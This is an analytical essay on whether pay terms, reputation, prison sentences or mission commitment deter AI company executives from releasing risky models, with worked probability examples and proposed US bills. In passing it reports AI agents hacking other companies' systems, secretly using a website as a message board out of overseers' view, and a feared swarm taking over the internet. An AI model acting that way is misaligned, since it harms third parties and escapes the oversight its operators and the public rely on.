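In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI declined to put a number on the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. When Fortune then asked Altman about such odds, he called a 10% chance of destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable and said that OpenAI had not taken such a risk, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reported his view that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. Taken literally, that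 would rule out a 0.1% risk too, but he has not said what he thinks the risk is.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has moved away from his 25 percent estimate. He told CNN that month that a single figure makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could*. He thought the chance of something going wrong would be very low if companies and governments chose well, but could be higher than the figures under discussion if they chose badly.

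Elon Musk's latest estimate, given to China Media Group, is a 90% chance of a good outcome and a 10% chance of a bad one, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). Two months earlier, several outlets reported that he had repeated his older estimate of 10% to 20% to The Economist. According to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026), the interviewer mentioned that range and Musk did not dispute it, which is a weaker endorsement.

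Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support probabilities of extinction. That is a good reason for the public not to rely on them. It matters less for predicting what an executive will do, because she acts on her beliefs whether or not she has evidence for them. But an executive who gives a number casually may not act on it.

### What continuing to build reveals

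All three men still run companies that build advanced AI. This does not show that Musk and Amodei accept at least a 10% chance of dying in exchange for wealth and fame.

These estimates, like Amodei's 25%, are for AI as a whole. If an executive thinks the risk is 10% with her company and 9.8% without it, stopping makes her only 0.2 percentage points safer. Her rivals can reason the same way, so they might all keep building while afraid of the result. She may also expect large benefits, or believe the technology is safer in her hands. Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits but that building it too fast was "reckless", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

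Musk has gone further. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*, he said he could see no way to stop AI, which fits the argument about rivals, but he also said he sometimes thinks "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it". Rivals would be no excuse if there were a stop button, so the remark suggests he might accept the gamble itself, at odds of around one in ten. In Jones's model, that is too much risk for a cautious person who expects only faster growth, but not for one who also expects to live twice as long. Musk was thinking aloud, though, and hedged the remark heavily.

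Their public positions in September are also consistent with fear. An executive who is afraid of dying but expects her rivals to carry on gains little by stopping alone, so she should want everyone to slow down together. Amodei asked for this in an essay, and Altman and Musk supported him. Musk also proposed that the leading companies test each other's models before release, according to Cumhuriyet. But a joint slowdown would also let each company slow down without falling behind, so an executive with no fear might favour it too. Altman had said in July that the difficulty was to keep a slowdown from looking like collusion, according to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años): «Es inaceptable asumir un 10%*.

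So far, fear of death has not by itself led any of the three executives to stop. Anyone who thinks self-preservation makes other controls unnecessary has to explain why it would work better later, when the race may be closer and the rewards larger.

### When disgrace deters

Disgrace has advantages over a clawback. The public can impose it without a court, and an executive cannot move her reputation abroad or give it away in advance. It may also hurt a billionaire more than a fine would, since she has more money than she can spend.

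Public anger can also influence executives before a catastrophe. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within days, Amodei had published his essay and Altman had said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Public anger may have hurried them, but more than 15 states were also investigating OpenAI, and both men may simply have been alarmed by what their own systems had done.

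An executive has less reason to fear disgrace if she expects to escape the blame. After extinction, nobody would be left to blame her. After a catastrophe, people would have to work out who was responsible, which may be hard if someone used a stolen copy of a model or combined the work of several companies. Much of the evidence would be in the company's own records. NPR reported that outside researchers found a group of OpenAI's agents had been using a German website as a message board since May. The researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about this and had not disclosed it, and the company did not respond to NPR's questions.

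She also needs a standing that others can take away. A hired manager in mid-career depends on what future employers think of her, but a founder who controls her company and owns billions of dollars of its shares does not need another job. When the editor of The Economist told Musk that people loathe him, he replied, "I don't care", according to International Business Times' *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*. He may care more than he admitted, or care about engineers' opinion but not the public's. Either way, his critics cannot easily punish him for ignoring them.

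The reputation an executive can lose is limited, just as the value of their shares is. A person who has caused 10,000 deaths has little reputation left to lose if the number turns out to be ten million.

An executive also gains fame if her company is the first to succeed. Altman told Fortune, "I know this will be the most important work I ever touch", and other chief executives probably feel the same way. An executive who delays a dangerous model will rarely get credit for preventing a disaster, and she will look timid if a rival releases a similar model safely. Suppose disgrace would hurt her ten times as much as the fame of being first would help her. She would then release the model at any risk of disaster below 1 in 11, or about 9%, the same threshold that her shares gave her.

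### One accident, many reputations

The public may also blame the whole industry for one company's accident. Trout compared this danger to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The meltdown killed nobody at the time, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power, including plants run by other companies. Trout expected an AI accident of this kind to damage every developer's reputation. Each developer has too little reason to prevent one, because its rivals would bear much of the loss.

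Suppose five AI companies are each worth $1.5 trillion, and a serious accident at any of them would reduce the value of all five by 20%. The industry would lose $1.5 trillion, but the company responsible would lose only $300 billion. Now suppose one company could spend $5 billion to make an accident less likely by one percentage point. This would save the industry an expected $15 billion but the company only $3 billion, so the company would not do it. An executive who owned 1.6% of the company would be $32 million poorer, on average, if it did.

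The result depends on whether the public can tell careful companies from careless ones. If the responsible company lost half its value, the precaution would save it an expected $7.5 billion, so the company would buy it. If customers also moved to its rivals, the rivals might gain from the accident. Trout's argument is therefore strongest when people blame AI in general, which seems likely if they cannot see how the companies differ.

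Because blame is shared, a careful executive also can't protect her own name by being careful. Her reputation depends on her least cautious rival. Trout connects this problem with the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can act alone. Suppose that five executives are all unwilling to take more than a 2% risk, and that a new kind of model actually carries a 5% risk. If their estimates are 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, four of them will hold the model back and the one who estimated 1% will release it. The most optimistic executive decides for everybody, even though the average estimate is correct and all five are equally afraid of death and disgrace.

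American nuclear utilities responded to Three Mile Island by founding the institute that inspects their plants. Trout proposed something similar for AI: a single specialized insurer, preferably owned jointly by the major developers, that would cover them against catastrophic risks. Like Friedman's shared liability, this would give each company a reason to watch its rivals. The insurer could also charge a careless company more without waiting for the public to work out whom to blame. Trout thought such an insurer was unlikely to appear unless a law required the companies to buy the cover.

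## The case for criminal liability

A person who has no money left can still lose years of her life to prison. Steven Shavell's 1985 article, *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, uses this to explain why the state should ever imprison people it could fine. A fine only moves money from one person to another, while prisons are expensive to run and waste the prisoner's time. The state should therefore add prison only where fines do not deter well enough.

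Suppose a man can gain $5,000 from a dangerous act and the police catch one offender in ten. A fine would have to be $50,000 to deter him, but he has only $30,000. The state can threaten to take all of it and add a prison term he dreads as much as losing another $20,000.

Shavell argues that the case for prison is strongest when offenders could do far more harm than they could pay for, gain a lot from the act, or are likely to escape punishment. All three conditions can be true of an AI company's chief executive, and neither the company nor an insurer can serve a prison sentence on the executive's behalf.

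### Baker's argument

The economist Dean Baker made the case for prosecuting AI executives in a September 2026 essay for Common Dreams. He compared executives who test AI without proper safeguards to drunk drivers, who knowingly make an accident much more likely. He argued that because these executives endanger other people for money, they should expect to lose their fortunes if something goes wrong, and perhaps to spend much of their lives in prison.

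Baker thought existing law could do much of this. He distrusted the people the Trump administration would choose to oversee AI and did not expect its Justice Department to prosecute in the public interest, so he looked to the states. His examples were an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, one that falsifies the trial data for a drug, and one that destroys a bank's records. He set extinction aside because he considered each of these disasters millions or even billions of times more likely. He gave no evidence for this, and it would put the chance of extinction below one in a million, far below Elon Musk's 10%, but his case for prosecution doesn't depend on that estimate.

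At least one state has already named a chief executive as a defendant in a civil suit. Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The attorney general wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

A criminal case would be harder. Dickinson Wright pointed out that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is difficult to show if a company didn't know its AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) was breaking into anything. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a Washington panel in October also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Some statutes require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk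 without good reason.

### Punishing harm and punishing conduct

Baker's analogy is to drunk driving, which is itself a crime, so the police can arrest a drunk driver who has hit nobody. His examples involve a different kind of offence. In the traffic-control example, prosecutors would act after the cars had crashed.

An offence triggered by harm fails in an extinction-level outcome for the same reason as a clawback: no court exists to impose the penalty. It does better than a clawback after a catastrophe, because the executive can go to prison even if she has no money left. But the threat may still be too remote to influence her. Take an early release with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, the point at which society would want her to stop. If the sentence for causing a catastrophe is 20 years, and prosecutors have an even chance of convicting her, her expected time in prison is

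0.002 × 0.5 × 20 years = 0.02 years

or about a week. Now suppose that the law requires an outside safety test before any release, and that the sentence for skipping it is two years. With the same chance of conviction, her expected time in prison is

0.5 × 2 years = 1 year

The first law would need a sentence of 1,000 years to threaten her with as much.

Whether one year deters her depends on what she gains from the release. With logarithmic utility, and by the same method that measured her fear of death, adding 10% to a $24 billion fortune makes her life about 0.6% better, which over 40 remaining years is worth about three months of life. If she counts a year in prison as a year lost, the law on testing deters her but the law on causing a catastrophe does not. If releasing first would make her life 5% better, it is worth two years to her, and the sentence for skipping the test has to be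 more than four years.

A law against dangerous conduct also works on an executive who doesn't believe in the danger. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, her expected sentence under the harm-based law is about nine hours in prison. But she faces a year for skipping the test, even if she is certain her model is harmless.

However, such a law does not price the risk. It gives an executive a reason to pass the test but no reason to do more, so its effectiveness depends on the test. Drunk-driving law works partly because a breath test can measure whether a driver is over a fixed limit. Nobody has an equivalent measure for what Baker calls "appropriate safeguards".

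### Britain's offence for bankers

The closest precedent is a harm-based offence. Section 36 of Britain's Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 allows courts to imprison a senior manager for up to seven years over a decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors have to prove that:

- she took the decision, agreed to it, or failed to take steps she could have taken to prevent it;
- she was aware at the time that carrying it out might cause the bank to fail;
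- her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her position; and
- the decision did cause the failure.

The parliamentary commission that called for a crime of reckless mismanagement expected convictions to be hard to secure, but hoped that the possibility of prison would make senior bankers more careful. The offence came into force in March 2016, and prosecutors do not appear to have brought any cases under it.

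This is weak evidence that the law has failed, because there have been few cases to which it could apply. It does not cover decisions made before 2016, including those that led to the 2008 crisis, and few British banks have failed since it took effect. Silicon Valley Bank's British arm probably met the Act's definition of failure when the Bank of England sold it to HSBC for £1 in 2023, but its trouble came from its American parent. The law may also have made some bankers more careful, an effect that court records would not show.

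The last element would be a serious weakness in an AI version. A banker who gambles recklessly with her bank does not commit this offence if the gamble succeeds. Likewise, an AI executive who ignored a 5% risk of catastrophe would have a 95% chance of committing no crime.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would apply the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to those who build and run AI agents. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. An agent has no state of mind in law, so the recklessness presumably has to be the operator's. Hawley likewise wrote of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way"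 in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

A developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to build reasonable safeguards against hacking if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is a lower standard than recklessness, because it covers a company that never realised the danger despite obvious evidence. A company that has tested its agent's hacking skills could hardly deny knowing about them.

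Murphy said the bill would force the heads of large AI companies "to develop responsibly or face prison time". But operators and developers are usually companies, which cannot go to prison. Unless the final law names executives, prosecutors would probably have to show that the chief executive personally took part in the offence, for example by refusing safeguards her engineers had asked for.

Since the sponsors present the bill as liability for hacking incidents, it would work like a financial charge for warning events, with prison added. The attorney general and the states could also ask a court to stop a company that was only attempting or conspiring to hack. But the bill covers only hacking, so an executive who released a model that helped someone make a pathogen would not break this law if no computer was attacked. The bill does not depend on AI being a threat to humanity's existence,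 and Hawley has said he does not know whether it is one.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is designed to apply before any harm occurs. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Their earlier summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human abilities.

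Two other prohibitions in the bill would affect companies sooner. The first would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The second would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning an advanced system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that "advanced" generally means trained with at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations.

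Under a proposed US bill, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. In their summary, the sponsors also promise penalties for attempts to get around the rules, and compare the maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

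Prosecutors would have to show recklessness about breaking the rule, but not that anyone foresaw a disaster. An executive who knew her system might have a banned trait and built it anyway could be guilty even if she thought it was safe.

| Offence | Who could be guilty | State of mind | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank failure | Senior managers | Awareness of the risk, with conduct far below what is reasonable | Yes |
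| Hawley–Murphy, running an agent | Operators | Knowingly running it, and recklessness about the damage | Yes |
| Hawley–Murphy, lack of safeguards | Developers | Knew or had reason to know it could hack | Apparently, though a court could step in earlier |
| Sanders–Casar | Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals | Recklessness about breaking the rule | No |

The rule on precursor traits is the weakest part of the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that the first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the sponsors say today's models can automate research. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. So the leading companies may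 already have systems the bill would ban.

The sponsors may want that result, but a jury would still have to decide what "could lead to" superintelligence. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. The pause is much clearer because a company can calculate the number of operations in a training run before it starts.

Neither bill has become law. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in November, and unpassed bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won both chambers, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Casar has suggested a narrower bill against AI that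 builds better AI. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could veto either.

### Sentences have a maximum too

An executive can lose only so many years to prison, just as she can lose only so much wealth, so a harm-based offence has the same limit as her pay. Fear of ruin alone cut the break-even probability of the executive with $24 billion to 1.2%. If a long prison term were as bad for her as losing her fortune, and conviction were certain, it would fall to about 0.6%, still three times society's.

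The limit matters less for an offence based on conduct. The executive who values being first at two years of her life would obey a law with a 20-year sentence if she thought her chance of conviction was above 10%. That chance might have to be higher in practice, because criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

### Catching an executive and proving what she knew

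A 10% chance seems achievable for a large training run, which needs a data centre, a lot of electricity and many staff. Some of those staff might report a violation, since current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill. A few people could hide a skipped safety test or the fine-tuning of an existing model more easily.

Prosecutors also tend to act only after a disaster, even when the law lets them act earlier. In 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Five years later a jury convicted the former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break mine safety rules. The prosecutors did not have to prove that he had caused the explosion, so in principle they could have charged him without one. But they built the case after the explosion, and he received one year in prison. Police catch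 drunk drivers before they crash because they stop cars on the road. A law on AI safeguards would similarly need inspectors who visit companies that have not had an accident.

Even when investigators find a violation, the chief executive can say, perhaps truthfully, that she knew nothing about it. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. An executive may not know what a particular agent did, but she can know whether anyone has tested the monitoring, and a law could make that her responsibility.

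Lawmakers have several ways to make knowledge easier to prove. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a House bill under which the commerce secretary could suspend AI development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face criminal penalties. An executive who has received a written order cannot easily claim ignorance of it, but the government must spot the danger in time to issue one.

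A law could also make a chief executive sign a statement that the required safeguards are in place. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and can get up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. A signed certification does not guarantee a conviction, though. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under that law, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of his former finance chiefs testified against him.

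The most drastic option is to drop the requirement that an executive knew about the offence. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so. His fine was $250. Lawmakers usually keep the penalties for such offences low, since most people would think it unjust to give someone a long sentence for something they did not know about.

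Fear of prosecution may also lead executives to avoid creating evidence. A chief executive could ask for safety advice only by phone, or tell her staff not to run a test whose result she would have to act on. A law can reduce this problem by making it an offence to skip the tests or fail to keep records. Executives are also less careful than one might expect, and some of the evidence against Blankenship came from phone calls he had recorded himself.

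### Work that moves abroad

A strict American law might push AI development to other countries. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called the Sanders–Casar ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and scientific advances. Other critics fear the ban would help China. The threat of prison would give executives a stronger reason to leave than a deferred bonus does.

Leaving would be difficult for the largest companies. Their data centres take years to build, many of their staff would not want to move, and the United States can write criminal laws that apply to its citizens abroad. A start-up with rented computers could leave much more easily. American prosecutors also could not stop foreign rivals from training the models that American executives had given up. The bill's sponsors propose international agreements and export controls for this reason. Without these measures, the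 law could prevent only part of the danger even if American executives obeyed it, and the total risk might rise if foreign rivals were less careful.

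## The case that commitment to a mission does what pay cannot

The threat of lost pay or prison is meant to deter an executive who would otherwise take the risk. The people who run AI companies mostly describe themselves differently. Dario Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he works on AI because it could greatly improve human life. He also wrote that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Anthropic's founders told investors that it is "a deeply values-driven organization", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Sam Altman said OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't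 go public this year*.

If executives are sincerely committed to the mission, nobody has to price the harm for them. An executive who cares about strangers considers harm to them when she makes decisions, whether or not a court or board could make her pay for it.

She doesn't have to be a saint. Take the executive with $24 billion in shares, who gains $2.4 billion from an early release worth $10 billion to society, and suppose that she values each dollar of benefit or harm to other people at w dollars of her own. For a $5 trillion catastrophe, she breaks even when (in billions of dollars)

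(1 − p) × (2.4 + 10w) = p × (24 + 5,000w)

| Value she puts on $1 of harm to others | $5 trillion catastrophe | $50 trillion catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 cent | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1 in 320,000 |
| 10 cents | 0.6% | 0.07% | 1 in 2.4 million |
| $1 | 0.25% | 0.025% | 1 in 6.5 million |
| Society's break-even point | 0.2% | 0.02% | 1 in 8 million |

An executive motivated only by money accepts a 9% risk however large the harm is. If she gives the harm even a tenth of its full weight, she accepts only 0.6%, and less as the harm grows. For debt-like pay to bring her down to 0.6%, the company would have to owe her about $350 billion.

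The table depends on her concern growing with the number of victims, but people's concern often does not. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If an executive feels no worse about ten million deaths than about ten thousand, her concern has a limit, much as her wealth limits how much money she can lose.

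### When money weakens the motive

Some economists think pay terms could make a conscientious executive less careful. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave one reason in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003). An employer often knows something a worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant a task is, and offering a bonus can reveal it. The worker may conclude that the task is bad or that the employer doesn't trust her. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), they added that people do good partly to look good to others and to themselves. Payment makes it harder to tell generosity from greed, so the good deed earns less respect.

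Some experiments support this case. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that late pick-ups roughly doubled when six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for them, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of being late. When Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered Swedes about $7 to become blood donors, the share of women who agreed fell from 52% to 30%. The share was 53% when the women could give the money to charity.

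An executive who would hold back a dangerous model because releasing it is wrong might likewise come to see a forfeited bonus as the price of releasing it. Suppose a contract adds $1 billion to what she loses in a catastrophe but halves her concern for others, from ten cents on the dollar to five. The probability of catastrophe at which she breaks even on a release rises from 0.6% to 1.0%, so she would accept more risk with the contract than without it.

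Nobody has tested whether money drives out conscience in AI executives, and a day-care fine of about $3 is a poor model for a billion-dollar trust. Large sums usually do change behaviour in the intended direction. These executives also already have a huge financial incentive, which mostly rewards speed. If money does drive out conscience, a $24 billion stake has had years to do so, and that would be a stronger reason to reduce stakes than to avoid penalties. The Swedish result also suggests the simple precaution of sending any forfeited pay to victims or to safety research instead of back to the company.

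### Giving away the money

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the offer price of $83 a share, each founder has promised to give away about $16 billion.

The promise leaves the financial break-even probability at 9%, because it shrinks gains and losses by the same proportion. When fear of ruin is included, the break-even probability for an executive who will give away 80% of her $24 billion rises from 1.2% to 1.5%. She becomes slightly more willing to take risks because she has less to lose.

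An executive's promise to give away most of her wealth matters more if she also cares about other people. If she gives their losses a tenth of the weight of her own, she breaks even at a 0.6% risk of catastrophe when she keeps all her wealth and at 0.3% when she keeps a fifth of it, because her own gain is then smaller relative to the harm to others.

That calculation assumes she no longer cares about the money she will give away, but a serious philanthropist might care about it a great deal. The early release would add $1.92 billion to her gifts. At $5,000 per life, roughly what charity evaluators estimate for the best health programmes, this would save 384,000 people. The catastrophe would kill 500,000 and also wipe out $19.2 billion of planned gifts, which could have saved 3.84 million. Counting only lives, she breaks even at about an 8% chance of catastrophe, almost the same as if she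 were selfish. Charities probably couldn't spend billions that well, but the example shows that a generous founder isn't necessarily cautious.

Most of the giving is still to come. Lichtenberg reported that 4.6 million of Amodei's shares, about 2% of his holding, are in donor-advised funds, which hold money for later gifts to charity. He no longer owns those shares, but he still votes them.

### A purpose in the charter

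Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company later changed this to "for the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

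This status protects a chief executive who gives up profit for safety, because shareholders will find it hard to sue her. It does little to force her to make that choice. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. People injured by a model have no claim under these rules. OpenAI's business has had the same status since October 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI gave up a similar one in 2024. So the status is weak evidence of what any particular executive will do.

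### An essay and a postponed listing

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The other two steps would also bind its rivals, so asking for them is weaker evidence of conviction.

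Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said its call for a slower pace was largely about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. That position is consistent, but it also let Anthropic keep selling everything it had.

Anthropic's spending is mixed evidence of commitment to its mission. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Safety research may need more people and fewer chips than other research, so the figure could understate the effort. The share is still modest for a company that describes safety as its reason for existing.

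OpenAI's postponed listing is weaker evidence of commitment to a mission than it first appears. In September, Altman said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be ill-advised to go public in 2026. But Ma noted that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, and that a top consideration was SpaceX's listing. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date. She added that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that OpenAI also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

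Safety may have been one reason among several. Staying private spares Altman new shareholders who might object to costly precautions, but postponing a share sale doesn't slow the development of any model. OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, is stronger evidence of commitment because the company gave up sales. Dagens PS cited reports that safety was the reason. But OpenAI already faced state investigations, which might have led even a company with no mission to hold the model back.

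### The pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to release a model it judged too dangerous until it had adequate safeguards. It has since weakened the policy more than once. Anthropic had also promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third, but in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections and without the full definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old system, and that its current policy specified which capabilities would require the fourth level. But that policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had promised in the first version.

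In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the pledge with goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He described the change as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that one company stopping while others move fast does not make the world safer.

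A person who cared only about humanity could believe this, and might be right. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. The episode shows a weakness in relying on a mission, because an executive committed to a goal can still decide that the goal now requires something else. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's similar complaint about an earlier period. The critic says Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and later released models that advanced the frontier.

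### Slowing down alone

In October Mowshowitz read Anthropic's share-sale filing and concluded that, apart from the evaluators, the company would not do any pacing on its own. In his reading, its business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

He overstated the first point, because Anthropic had already slowed one step alone. It disclosed in the same filing that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, which could cost investors money, as Yeni Şafak reported.

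Mowshowitz seems to be right about a longer slowdown. The passages the press has quoted contain no promise to go slower for long if rivals refuse to do the same. In the earlier draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

Amodei went further a month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on its successors. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In October he had said that Anthropic held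 back its Mythos model from February to June, and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, that was a much larger sacrifice than the six weeks, although releasing a model that excels at hacking could also have brought lawsuits.

### How a mission can raise the risk

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping AI development altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and companies can build it safely. All three appeal to the good of humanity, and the first two can lead an executive who cares about humanity to take risks that a selfish one would refuse.

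Suppose an executive thinks that her release carries a 5% risk of the $5 trillion catastrophe, and that if she waits, a careless rival will go first with a 6% risk. Going first reduces the expected harm by $50 billion, so caring about others gives her an extra reason to hurry. She will accept almost any risk below her rival's. If five executives each believe that their own release is the safest, all of them will race out of concern for humanity, even though at most one of them can be right.

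Amodei hopes that a leading company can instead start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices to win staff and customers. He accepts that this works better when the company is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is therefore also racing to superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are far from adequate. They disagree partly about how inadequate those practices are, which neither can measure.

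Large expected benefits have a similar effect. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent half of these deaths, each year of delay would cost 30 million lives. An executive who cared equally about everyone now alive would then accept an extra extinction risk of

30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4%

to get the cures a year sooner. That is 30,000 times the figure of 1 in 8 million for a release worth only $10 billion. She would even accept a certain catastrophe that killed 500,000 people. If she also counted future generations, she would be far more cautious, because extinction would prevent all their lives and a year's delay would prevent few of them. Two people equally devoted to humanity can therefore disagree completely about whether to wait.

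An executive deciding whether to delay can't rely fully on both the argument that her rivals will build the technology anyway and the argument that delay would postpone the cures. If the first is right, her delay barely postpones them. If her delay would postpone them by a year, her rivals must be about a year behind, and she has time to be careful.

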